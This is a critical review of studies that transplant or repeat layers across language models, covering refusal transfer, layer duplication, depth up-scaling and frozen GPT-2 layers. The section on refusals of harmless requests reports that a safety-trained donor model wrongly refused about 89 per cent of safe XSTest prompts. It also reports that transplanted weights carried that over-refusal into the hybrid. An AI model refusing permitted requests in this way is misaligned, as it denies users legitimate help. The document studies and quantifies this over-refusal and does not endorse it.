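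Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated in the MLP weights, but transformers have many more MLP weights than attention weights. By the published dimensions of the DeepSeek recipient's design, its 28 layers contain about 5.7 billion MLP weights and 0.82 billion attention weights. A fairer comparison is between all the attention weights and four layers of MLP weights, which total 0.81 billion. When Zong and colleagues tested every four-layer MLP block separately, a block produced an average of 3.6, 2.4 and 6.7 refusals on the three sets, while the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. The attention weights therefore did about as well as a similar number of MLP weights. Most of the refusal does move with the MLP weights, but that may be because most of the weights are MLP weights.

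The evidence on depth is also weaker than it looks. For each pair and each set of prompts, the researchers ran a greedy search, copying first the MLP block that added the most refusals, then the block that added the most to the resulting hybrid, and so on until they had copied them all. All six searches chose the block of layers 8 to 11 first, counting from zero. But in four searches this block beat the next best by a single refusal. In the other two it tied on refusals and was chosen because it produced more safe answers that weren't refusals. In one of those ties, on the Llama pair's SGXSTest prompts, no single block produced any refusals.

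Six matching choices are unlikely to be luck, so layers 8 to 11 probably matter somewhat more than others. But on the 100 prompts, they produced 13 refusals, and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. When the researchers copied half the DeepSeek donor's layers at once, the second half produced 44 refusals and the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, produced 24. In the Llama pair, the first half did better.

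### Blocks that work only together

If each block contributed its own refusals regardless of the others, the score for any set of blocks S would be the sum of the blocks' separate scores:

v(S) = Σ v({i}), summed over the blocks i in S

In the Llama pair, copying the eight MLP blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt, and copying them together produced 21. On AdvBench the figures were 1 and 17.

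No four-layer block produced more than 10 of 30 refusals in either pair, and in the Llama pair no block had much effect until several others were in place. This counts against a self-contained refusal part, because copying such a part should transfer most of the donor's refusals, and copying anything else should add little. On Cummins's account, a block's causal role in refusing harmful requests depends on which other donor blocks the hybrid contains, so a block may be important even if copying it alone has almost no effect.

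The blocks may still contribute independently inside the network, since a refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose each of eight blocks pushes the model two units towards refusing, and the model refuses at ten. Four blocks would not cause a refusal but five would, even though their effects simply add up. To distinguish this from a real interaction between the blocks, researchers would need a continuous measure, such as the probability that the model begins its answer with a refusal.

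Zong and colleagues place more weight on cases where adding a donor block lowered the score. On TwinPrompt, the DeepSeek hybrids went from 7 refusals with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. An added block lowered the score at least once in five of the six searches, but it was not always the same block. The first fall in both TwinPrompt searches came when layers 0 to 3 were added, while adding those layers raised the Llama pair's SGXSTest score from 2 to 8.

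Some of these falls are probably noise. The researchers tested the hybrids from all three DeepSeek searches on 30 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound risky. Each search ends with all seven blocks in place, so the three final hybrids are identical, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 of the prompts.

The search method also makes a late fall likely. At each step it keeps the best of several noisy scores, which tends to be high partly by luck. At the last step only one block remains, so there is no choice of scores. The fall came at this step on the DeepSeek pair's TwinPrompt and SGXSTest prompts, and on the 100 prompts. In the larger test it was from 64 to 61, well within the margin of error. The fall from 24 to 19 may be real, but the jump from 3 refusals with the blocks copied separately to 21 with them copied together is much better evidence that the effects of copied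 blocks are not simply additive.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports restoring over 90 per cent of safety performance by replacing the activations of about 5 per cent of a model's neurons with those of a safer model. The safer model had used all its weights to compute those activations for the same prompt. The result therefore shows that a few neurons can pass on the decision to refuse, but not that their weights could produce that decision in another model.

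### Refusals of harmless requests

When the researchers copied all the DeepSeek donor's MLP weights, the hybrid also refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests. They had filtered these requests in the same way as the harmful ones, keeping only those that the donor refused and the recipient answered. The 37 per cent is therefore the share of the donor's wrong refusals that carried over with the weights, not the hybrid's refusal rate on harmless requests in general. In the larger test, the share was 33 out of 100.

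Zhang and colleagues found that the donor fully refused 88.8 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 8.4 per cent for the model before safety training. A larger version of the donor refused to explain how best to execute a risky plan. The researchers suggest this happened because the training set contained only requests that the model should refuse.

Training therefore strengthened whatever features led to refusals on those 15,000 requests, and included no examples in which refusing was wrong. The new weights were meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, but training selected them for something closer to refusing requests that resemble the ones in the training set. If that is right, the copied weights are still doing what they were selected to do when the hybrid refuses a request by mistake.

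In the larger test, the hybrid reproduced 61 per cent of the donor's correct refusals but only 33 per cent of its mistaken ones. One possible reason is that the donor refuses harmless requests less firmly, so a partial transplant more often fails to make the hybrid refuse them.

Zong and colleagues suggest that the Llama donor's refusals may be more selective, because its full MLP transplant produced no mistaken refusals on TwinPrompt. But only five harmless prompts passed the filter, and even a hybrid that wrongly refused 45 per cent of harmless prompts would answer all five about one time in twenty. On SGXSTest, the same transplant wrongly refused 3 of 18 prompts.

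### The ancestry of the Llama recipient

The Hugging Face page shows that the DeepSeek donor was made from the exact model used as its recipient. It is less clear whether the same is true of the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues write that the Llama donor was fine-tuned from the "instruct variant" of Llama-3.1-8B, and the hosting company Featherless' listing for the donor, *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), also gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its parent. But Zong and colleagues call the recipient simply Llama-3.1-8B, which is Meta's name for the version without instruction training.

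They may have shortened the name. If they did use the version without instruction training, the weights differ for two reasons:

donor − recipient = (donor − Instruct) + (Instruct − recipient)

The first bracket is the developer's safety training. The second is all the training Meta used to turn a text-continuation model into an assistant, including its own safety training. Copying MLP weights would then transfer parts of both, and the refusals might come more from Meta's training than from the safety dataset. A recipient that was never trained as an assistant might also need many changes before it could phrase a refusal, which would help explain why copying single blocks had so little effect. Repeating the test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the recipient would settle this. Until then, the DeepSeek pair is better evidence about safety training.

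### Three, four and six correct answers

Namkyung Yoon's group tried to move mathematical skill in a similar way in *Beyond Learning* (2026). They used two pairs of models: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and its update Phi-3.5-mini, and Google's Gemma-2-2B with and without instruction training. They gave both models in each pair the same mathematics problems, measured how strongly each weight matrix responded, and copied the K matrices whose responses differed most, with K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. They tested the results on 50 problems from MATH-500, a standard collection, under five limits on answer length.

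The most striking result is a recovery of 300 per cent, with answers limited to 32 tokens. The paper gives 6 per cent accuracy for the recipient, 8 for the donor and 12 for the hybrid. On 50 problems, these are three, four and six correct answers:

R = (6 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 3, or 300 per cent

R would have been 150 per cent if the donor had given one more correct answer, and undefined if it had given one fewer. The group take the result as a sign that the copied matrices combine with the rest of the recipient to outperform both models. Three extra correct answers are weak evidence for that, especially since the prompt asks for a step-by-step solution and 32 tokens leave hardly any room for one. A hybrid could score higher just by giving its final answer sooner.

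The hybrid in that row is also the best of five, one for each value of K. If copying made no difference and every hybrid had a 6 per cent chance of solving each problem, a single hybrid would get six or more right about 8 per cent of the time. The best of five independent hybrids would do so about 33 per cent of the time. The real hybrids share most of their weights and answer the same problems, so their figure should lie between these two. With five values of K, five answer lengths and two pairs of models, there were 50 hybrids in all, and 300 per cent is the highest recovery among them.

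The group also chose the donor after scoring both models. Phi-3.5 was the donor at 32 and 512 tokens, and Phi-3 at 64 and 128. If two models are about equally good, one may score lower on these 50 problems just by chance. Almost any change to that model could then raise its score on the same problems, even if no skill had transferred.

Raw counts give a better picture than the percentages:

| Models and answer limit | Recipient, out of 50 | Donor | Best hybrid | Reported recovery |
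|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 32 tokens | 3 | 4 | 6 | 300% |
| Phi, 64 tokens | 8 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Phi, 128 tokens | 8 | 15 | 13 | 71% |
| Phi, 512 tokens | 18 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Gemma, 32 tokens | 3 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Gemma, 128 tokens | 3 | 11 | 5 | 25% |
| Gemma, 256 tokens | 3 | 18 | 6 | 20% |
| Gemma, 512 tokens | 3 | 15 | 7 | 33% |

Every recovery of 100 per cent or more comes from a gap of one or two answers. The row for Phi at 128 tokens is the most convincing, because the donor was seven answers ahead and the hybrid recovered five of those. In the Gemma pair, where instruction training opened gaps of 8 to 15 answers, the best hybrid recovered at most a third of the gap.

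The Gemma selection consisted mostly of attention matrices, 57 out of 64 in the best hybrids at the three longer limits. This does not necessarily conflict with the strong effect of MLP weights in the refusal experiments, because the two studies chose weights differently. Yoon's group ranked matrices by how much their activations differed, which may not reflect how much each matrix matters to the answer. They did not report copying the same number of randomly chosen matrices for comparison. Lee and colleagues compared their chosen layers with others, so their results on mathematics are more reliable than those of Yoon's group.

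### Why related models can exchange weights

Copying can work without a connector because fine-tuning leaves most of a model as it was. Take a layer with weights W in the recipient and W + Δ in the donor, where Δ is the change from safety training. For a given prompt, the layer receives activations x in the recipient and x + δ in the donor, because earlier donor layers have changed as well. Leaving out the non-linear steps, the layer computes

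in the donor: (W + Δ)(x + δ) = Wx + Δx + Wδ + Δδ

in the hybrid: (W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx

If δ is small, the copied layer does almost the same thing in both models. The last term, Δδ, appears only if both this layer and an earlier one have changed. It is one way two copied blocks can have an effect that neither has alone.

Measurements suggest that δ is usually small until late in the network. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared open language models before and after fine-tuning. In a model with 32 billion weights, the similarity between the two versions' activations (on a scale from 0 to 1) stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. That score ignores rotations, so it cannot show that the two versions share coordinates. But a rotation of the coordinates would have changed the average activation, which hardly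 moved until the last few layers.

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Any weight matrix can be split into directions it reads from, directions it writes to, and a strength for each pair. In experiments on BERT, an early language model from Google, putting the pretrained directions back into a fine-tuned model reduced performance only slightly. Swapping directions between models fine-tuned for different tasks also did little harm in most cases. Fine-tuning seems mainly to adjust how strongly a model uses its existing directions, so a matrix from a related model still reads from and writes to the right ones.

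The same reasoning applies to siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) combined layers from a model fine-tuned on mathematics with layers from a sibling fine-tuned on another language, and the languages with the least training data benefited most. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) compared the weight changes in six siblings, each trained to reason in a different language. The changes had little in common in the first and last layers but much more in layers 13 to 22, so middle layers may be easier to exchange between such siblings. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) applies the idea to safety training. For each layer, or separately for its attention and MLP weights, the method chooses between the weight change from a safety-trained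 model and the one from a multilingual sibling.

Layers from related models also seem to depend less on the neighbours they trained with than Yosinski and colleagues' image layers did. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) compared two ways to make a model in which only some layers have learned mathematics. The first froze the other layers from the start. The second trained every layer, then reset those same layers to their original weights. Resetting worked better, even though the layers that kept their training had lost the neighbours they trained with.

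## Layers repeated or inserted at a different depth

Zong and colleagues copied each layer into the same position in a closely related model. Moving a layer to a different depth is a harder test, because the layer receives activations it never received in training. Both its depth (how many layers come before it) and its order relative to its immediate neighbours can matter.

### Seven layers run twice

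In 2024, a model with seven repeated layers took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable language models. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) explains that David Noel Ng built the model on two gaming graphics cards without changing any weights.

The idea came partly from Goliath-120b, which a user called Alpindale released in November 2023. It interleaves overlapping stretches of layers from two fine-tuned Llama 2 models, so activations that have already passed through 16 layers of one model enter the other at layer 8, counting from zero. Goliath still worked, even though it had no trained connectors like those in the hybrids of image classifiers that can also work after a jump back to an earlier layer. Ng guessed that early layers turn text into a common internal form, middle layers do the reasoning, and late layers turn the result back into text.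 If so, running some middle layers twice might improve the reasoning.

To find the best layers to repeat, Ng used Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba. For a pair of numbers (i, j), the model runs layers 0 to j − 1, then goes back to layer i and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. Ng tried all 3,240 possible pairs on two quick tests. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without any working. The other was EQ-Bench, in which a model rates how strongly people in a described situation would feel particular emotions. The pair (45, 52) did best on the two tests combined.

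Ng then repeated layers 45 to 51 in a version of Qwen2-72B that another developer had fine-tuned, and submitted the result to the leaderboard. He reports gains of up to 17.72 per cent, the largest on a test called MuSR. These must be percentages of the old scores, because his average gain of 2.61 per cent is only correct if they are. The table converts them to points.

| Test | Score with repeated layers | Change in points |
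|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −1.7 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 58.77 | +1.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 38.97 | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +0.5 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | 23.72 | +3.6 |
| MMLU-PRO (exam questions) | 49.20 | +0.2 |
| Average | 44.75 | +1.1 |

Ng did not use any of these six tests to choose the block, so the gains can't be due to picking whichever of the 3,240 candidates scored best on them by chance. But he gives no margins of error and describes no leaderboard entries with other blocks repeated, so the scores don't show whether these seven layers are special or many other blocks would have done as well.

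In his quick tests, repeating a single middle layer nearly always lowered the scores, often by a lot. In his announcement, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), he wrote that only blocks of about seven layers work. But in the full results, repeating almost any stretch that ended before about layer 60 improved the arithmetic scores, and only the emotion test had small patches of improvement surrounded by losses. In a newer model called GLM-4.7, blocks that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if they were about 8 to 11 layers long. The emotion test had no such patch of improvement in that model.

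### Newer models and small replications

Ng's second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), repeats layers in Qwen3.5-27B. According to a Korean-language summary of the post, he searched about two million combinations of repeated layers, using a predictive model to avoid testing each one. Single continuous blocks in the middle improved the score more, relative to the computation they added, than complicated combinations did. The best trade-off between score and added computation was the pair (33, 34), which added 1.56 per cent. In Ng's notation that pair repeats one layer, and one layer in 64 is 1.56 per cent. If the summary is right, repeating a single layer can help, which weakens Ng's main reason for thinking that the layers work only as a block.

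Ng also tried adding the same block several times. He wrote in a forum discussion of *LLM Neuroanatomy II* that this did not help, which he found somewhat surprising.

Other people have also tested models with repeated layers, mostly on few questions. *I replicated David Ng's RYS method on consumer AMD GPUs* (2026) reports tests of 50 questions each on a 24-billion-weight model called Devstral. With layers 12 to 14 repeated, its score rose from 11 correct to 38 on logic puzzles, from 24 to 32 on school mathematics, and from 36 to 39 on programming. The last two gains could be chance. The first could not, but the original score of 11 is about what guessing would give, since puzzles of this type offer between three and seven possible answers. A model this large should do better, and it may have been giving answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. Repeating the layers could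 then have changed how the model answered rather than how well it reasoned.

Findings on model size conflict. Ng found no block in smaller models that helped across different tasks, and suggested that large models separate their functions more cleanly. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports the opposite, with gains in models under 3 billion weights and losses in models of 7 billion or more. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 10.0 per cent on tests of 250 questions, so the smallest was a single question. *CircuitProbe* also chose its layers differently, by looking for the depth at which the rate of change in the activations settles. This method may pick a poor block in a large model where an exhaustive search would find a good one.

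Results also differ on which layers are worth repeating. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated only the attention part of each layer, and often got a significant improvement from repeating the first few layers once or twice. In Ng's arithmetic test, repeating the very first layers hurt performance. This may be because Ng's method also repeats the feed-forward weights.

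### Three explanations for the gain

Ng thinks that pretraining forms "circuits", groups of neighbouring layers that carry out successive steps of one operation. In his view, repeating one step is useless, but repeating the whole group lets the model apply the operation again to its first result. Another explanation is that middle layers all make small, similar adjustments to the running sum, so a few more adjustments do little harm and sometimes help. A third possibility is that repetition weakens something harmful. For example, if training a model to be a polite assistant made it worse at reasoning, disturbing the layers responsible could restore some of that ability.

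These explanations are easier to compare in symbols. Let F(x) be everything a block adds to the running sum x. Running the block twice gives

x + F(x) + F(x + F(x))

If the block's response hardly changes between the two passes, the result is close to x + 2F(x), which only doubles the block's contribution. Researchers could build that version by computing F(x) once and adding it twice. If it scored as well as the real repetition, running the block on its own first result would have no added benefit. Ng did not make this comparison.

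Other tests could help distinguish these explanations. If a block is a unit, its boundaries should stay in the same place when researchers use new questions of the same type. If layers make small adjustments, repeating many different blocks should help a little, and reducing the size of each extra adjustment should make repetition safer. If the gain comes from undoing assistant training, it should be absent in models that never had that training.

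The existing evidence fits the small-adjustments explanation best, though not perfectly. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeated ranges of layers in frozen models, using interpolation to keep the activations stable, and found modest but consistent gains. In Ng's arithmetic tests, repeating blocks from all over the first three quarters of the network improved results, which also suggests a widespread effect. His patchy emotion results and the clear limits in GLM-4.7 are better evidence for the units explanation, but he would need to find the same limits again with far more than 16 questions.

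One plausible reason that middle layers can take their own output as input is that they all use roughly the same internal form. In the forum discussion of *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng reports that by layer 10, activations were more similar for the same content in two languages than for different content in the same language. If the middle layers do share a form, jumping back from layer 51 to layer 45 changes less than one might expect. That would explain why the model still works after the jump, but not why it improves.

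### Swapped layers in looped and grown models

Ng and his imitators worked with models that other people had trained. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, trained their own, which let them control how the layers came to be there. Their main comparison used 24-layer models of up to 1.7 billion weights:

- An ordinary model trained with all 24 layers from the start.
- A grown model started shallow. At intervals during training, the researchers copied layers in the middle and inserted the copies there, after which each copy trained separately.
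- A fully looped model had only four layers, which ran six times in succession with the same weights throughout training.
- A partly looped model had four layers at each end that ran once, and four in the middle that ran four times.

On simple reasoning exercises, such as working out the value of a variable after several assignments, the grown model scored 48.0 and the ordinary one 34.6. The partly looped model scored 39.9 with half as many distinct layers as the ordinary model, while the fully looped one scored 33.8.

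The researchers then swapped layers in the middle of the trained models. Swapping even one layer hurt the fully looped model considerably more than the others, and larger swaps gave the same pattern. Each layer of the fully looped model works at six different depths with identical weights, so it can't depend on being at any one depth, but the swaps show that it depends heavily on the order of its neighbours. The partly looped model was about as robust as the ordinary and grown ones, and Kapl and colleagues think this is because separate layers at the two ends handle the input and output.

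Kapl and colleagues found a similar regularity when they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn and measured how much that later layer's effect on subsequent tokens changed. In the grown and partly looped models, every fourth layer depended strongly on most of the layers before it, and the copied or looped block was also four layers long. The way engineers build a model can therefore create groups of layers with regular boundaries, which gives some support to the idea that units exist. However, the researchers did not find this pattern in a model built the ordinary way, and Ng's models were presumably built that way too.

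They also repeated four-layer blocks in the finished models, much as Ng had done. The grown models improved by up to a factor of two on one word-copying exercise, even though they had never run a block twice in training. The first extra pass gave the largest gain, scores usually peaked with the second, and further passes often lowered them. The ordinary model rarely improved. None of these models had been through assistant training, so undoing its effects can't explain the grown models' gains, though it could still explain some of Ng's.

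Ordinary models also benefit from repeated layers if the repetition is part of training. The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-weight models on extra mathematics, either normally or with layers 8 to 11 running twice. Repeating the layers raised the ordinary model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10.6 to 12.6 per cent, and the grown model's score from 13.3 to 17.4 per cent.

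### Copies that go on training

Ng suspects that repetition does the most damage where the model jumps back to an earlier layer, and that a little fine-tuning there would repair it. Four later models derived from his took the top places on the leaderboard, all after further training. Ng concedes that some leaderboard entries were trained on the test questions, so the final rankings are weak evidence.

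Companies use a larger version of this procedure, called depth up-scaling, to make a bigger model without training one from scratch. They add copied layers to a trained model and then continue its training. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025) describe the main methods in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*. SOLAR copies the lowest 24 layers and the highest 24 layers of a 32-layer model, then stacks the second copy on the first. In the resulting 48-layer model, layers 9 to 24 of the original (counting from one) appear twice. Before further training, this is the same as Ng's operation with a block of 16 layers.

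LLaMA Pro does more to protect the original model. It inserts a copied layer after every few original ones and sets the copy's output weights to zero, so the copy adds nothing to the running sum and the enlarged model at first behaves exactly like the old one. It then trains only the copies. On Cummins's account, a copy has no function at first, since it contributes nothing to what the model can do, and it acquires one only as training moves its output weights away from zero.

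*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), from the Korean telecoms company KT, describes expanding a model from 32 layers and 8 billion weights to 48 layers and 11.5 billion weights. KT's engineers copied layers from between the 7th and 29th, where each layer's output points in almost the same direction as its input. They published scores from before and after each step.

| Test | Original, 32 layers | Right after copying, 48 layers | After training on 100 billion more tokens |
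|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.94 | 52.05 | 62.61 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 74.98 | 74.43 | 79.36 |
| KMMLU (Korean exam questions) | 29.36 | 29.60 | 47.67 |
| HAERAE (Korean language and culture) | 56.18 | 56.82 | 78.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.48 | 12.89 | 49.20 |

Adding 50 per cent more layers made almost no difference to the scores. The largest change was a drop of 1.6 points on GSM8K, which is 21 of its 1,319 problems and could be due to chance. The KMMLU result is less informative than it looks, because each question has four possible answers and the original model scored only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

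The whole model clearly kept its abilities after the copying, but the copied layers may not have done useful work in their new places. The engineers had chosen layers that change their input very little, so adding copies of them should also change the scores very little. Unlike Ng's block, these copies brought no general improvement in reasoning when first inserted.

The final column shows large gains, but KT's table has no row for the 8-billion-weight model after the same extra training. The new training text was of higher quality than the old and included more Korean and mathematics, the subjects with the largest gains. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra layers. Cao and colleagues include such a control, in which they continue training the unexpanded model on the same text.

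They also argue that copying has a hidden drawback, because neurons with the same number in two layers usually have different functions. Averaging two neighbouring layers mixes unrelated neurons, so their own method matches up the neurons before it averages. This objection is less convincing for layers copied whole, because a whole layer includes both its internal neurons and the weights that read from them, and all the layers of a transformer use the same coordinates for the running sum.

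### Where copied attention heads end up

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) followed individual components to see whether a copied one keeps its function once it starts training separately, which benchmark scores can't show. Each layer's attention weights are divided into several heads that work in parallel. Some are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

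The researchers grew a model from 4 layers to 36, then traced the twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training back through the copying. Ten of them came from two heads in the original four-layer model, both of which were already strong induction heads before the first copying step. The descendants of each head had the same position within their layers, which were a multiple of four apart and ranged from near the bottom of the network to much higher up.

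Early copying steps disrupted the behaviour, but it soon recovered with further training. To check that the heads mattered, the researchers replaced their outputs with average values. When they did this to larger numbers of heads, the grown model's ability to learn from examples in its input fell more than the ordinary model's.

This is unusually direct evidence that parts can keep their function at a new depth, even while training is free to change them. It satisfies the causal-role account, because the copies still do what their ancestor did and the model relies on them. It also fits the accounts based on selection, since later training could have overwritten the behaviour but preserved it. The sample is biased, though, because the researchers started from the strongest heads at the end and so were bound to find lines of descent that had kept the behaviour. The figures don't show how many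 copies of the same two heads lost it. Descent was less concentrated among heads of another type, which pass on what task a set of examples illustrates. Six of the final twelve descended from two ancestors.

### Middle layers retrained and inserted early

Mi:dm's engineers kept the copied layers near their original depth. In *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)*, Ahmad Al-Zuraiqi retrained middle layers on their own and then moved them to the beginning of a network. He took layers 4 to 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 and placed them directly between the model's frozen input step, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and its output step. He trained them there on 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, then used them to replace three layers at the beginning of a complete GPT-2 and trained the hybrid for several more passes.

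Al-Zuraiqi measures perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so lower is better. The retrained layers gave a perplexity of 3.50 when inserted at layer 1 and 9.58 when inserted at layer 10. Two larger models also did best with early insertion. He concludes that engineers should extract middle layers and insert them early.

A simpler explanation is that retraining adapted the three middle layers to an early position. During retraining they received their input straight from the token step, as a network's first layers do, so they later worked best near that position. Cao and colleagues found that new layers work better in the upper half of a network, but their new layers came from the layers on either side of them.

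Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. The best perplexity for each of the two larger models is 1.00, which would mean predicting nearly every token of unseen text with certainty. The comparison with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, depends on which of the paper's two GPT-2 experiments one reads:

| Method on GPT-2 | Perplexity in the main comparison | Perplexity in the resource comparison |
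|---|---|---|
| Retrained middle layers | 17.33 | 27.99 (replacing layers), 38.68 (with connectors) |
| LoRA | 668.40 | 38.51 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 1,352.05 | 35.50 |

The method's claimed 38.6-fold advantage over LoRA comes from the main comparison. In the other comparison, the advantage is 1.4-fold, and the version with connectors does no better than LoRA. Both experiments used 1,000 training passages, and the paper does not explain why LoRA's perplexity differs so much between them. The more believable results also compare methods of very different sizes, since replacing layers trains 28.5 per cent of GPT-2's weights and LoRA only 0.24 per cent.

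A fairer baseline would keep GPT-2's own layers and train the same five (the three that the transplant replaced and one neighbour on each side) for as long as the transplanted layers were trained in total. Al-Zuraiqi did not run this control, so the improvement could come entirely from training five layers on Wikipedia text, regardless of where three of them came from. He did show that a saved set of layers gives the same perplexity after loading as before saving, but this only tests the file format.

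## Language-model components used for images and other new tasks

Ng's repeated layers and Zong and colleagues' copied layers still processed text. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) instead used GPT-2's layers to process sequences of bits, pixels and amino acids, without changing the main weights learned from text.

### GPT-2 with bits, pixels and proteins

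The researchers froze all the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2's 12 layers and trained four small parts around them:

- a new input layer, which turns each piece of data into a list of 768 numbers
- the numbers that mark each token's position
- the scales and offsets in layer normalisation
- a new output layer, which reads only the last token.

For small photographs, these parts contained about 106,000 weights, or 0.086 per cent of the network. The input and output layers handled one token at a time, so the model could combine information from different tokens only through the frozen attention weights.

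The seven tasks have little in common with text. In bit memory, the model receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and must restore the hidden bits. In bit XOR, it marks where two five-bit strings differ. List operations are nested calculations, such as finding the maximum of a list that itself contains a minimum. Two tasks use MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, cut into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A harder version of CIFAR-10 gives the model greyscale photographs one pixel at a time. In the last task, the model assigns a protein to one of 1,195 types of fold.

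For comparison, the researchers froze a GPT-2 with ordinary random weights and trained the same small parts. In another control, they gave the random weights the same scale as the pretrained ones, as Raghu and colleagues had done with image networks. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Task | Pretrained on text | Random, same scale | Random, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 75.8 |
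| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| List operations | 38.4 | 37.4 | 34.3 |
| Digits | 98.0 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| Photographs | 68.2 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Photographs, one pixel at a time | 38.6 | 33.1 | 36.1 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 11.0 | 9.3 |

The pretrained weights beat the ordinary random ones on every task except bit XOR, which both solved. On bit memory, the ordinary random network scored barely above the roughly 75 per cent that a program would get by copying the visible bits and guessing the rest.

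Lu and colleagues conclude that better-scaled starting weights cannot replace language training. Their results on photographs support this, since matching the scale of the language-trained weights lowered the scores there. But matching the scale alone produced the whole gain from language training on bit memory, 87 per cent of it on digits, 76 per cent on list operations and half on proteins. On those four tasks, much of the apparent transfer from language may come from the scale of the starting weights.

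On two tasks, the frozen attention weights picked out relevant parts of the input. In bit memory, tokens in the first layer attended to the stored string most similar to the damaged one, and in bit XOR they attended to the two bits the model had to compare. A frozen random network showed the same pattern on bit XOR, but more weakly. The other tasks produced no easily interpretable patterns.

The advantage of pretraining was clearer in shorter networks. With two layers, the pretrained network scored 36 per cent on list operations and the random one scored 16 per cent. With six layers, they scored 38 and 35 per cent. Pretrained layers seem to combine information from separate tokens in fewer steps, though random layers do nearly as well when there are enough of them.

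### How the learning rate changed the comparison

Lu and colleagues also claimed that the frozen network did about as well as a transformer with every weight trained on the new task. The comparison was uneven. On photographs, the frozen network that scored 72.1 per cent had 36 layers, while the fully trained network that scored 70.3 per cent had three.

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found a larger problem with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Lu and colleagues had used the same rate, 0.001, for all but one task. For networks in which every weight could change, that rate was just below the point where accuracy collapses.

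Rothermel's group tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four of the tasks, chose the best on separate validation data and ran each setting three times. They also fixed the program for the list-operations task, which had cut off the ends of long expressions, including the closing brackets, so their scores on that task are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Network | List operations | Digits | Photographs | One pixel at a time |
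|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| All weights trained, random start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| All weights trained, pretrained start | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With well-chosen learning rates, the best fully trained network beat the frozen pretrained one by 11.5 to 13.1 points on three tasks. This contradicts the claim that frozen language layers match full training.

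The more modest claim still holds, because frozen pretrained weights beat frozen random ones on all four tasks, although on digits the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5. Training selected these weights for predicting text, so their use on photographs looks like co-option. It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from learned features, because Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat the control with random weights of matching scale.

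### A language-model block inside an image classifier

Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, used much less of the language model and let nearly everything else learn. They took the last block of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, and placed it after the last block of a vision transformer. If F is the frozen block and z the image activations, the new part computes

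z′ = L₂(F(L₁(z)))

where L₁ and L₂ are trained linear layers that convert the activations to LLaMA's size and back. The researchers trained the vision transformer from scratch with the block in place. They also removed LLaMA's position markings and the rule that stops a token from attending to later ones, so the frozen weights were working far outside the conditions in which they had trained.

With the block, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points in vision transformers of three sizes. The block also improved action recognition in video and slightly improved forecasts of road users' paths. Results on three-dimensional shapes were mixed.

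For the middle-sized vision transformer, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 80.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the LLaMA block but kept the two linear layers, with a simple non-linear step between them, the network scored 80.4. Half the gain therefore came from the extra trained weights, leaving 0.3 points for the block itself. Confirming such a small difference would require repeated training runs.

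Pang and colleagues ran another control with a randomly initialised block, but they trained it with the rest of the network. This control tests whether a larger network would do as well. A frozen random block of the same scale would better test whether the features learned from text matter.

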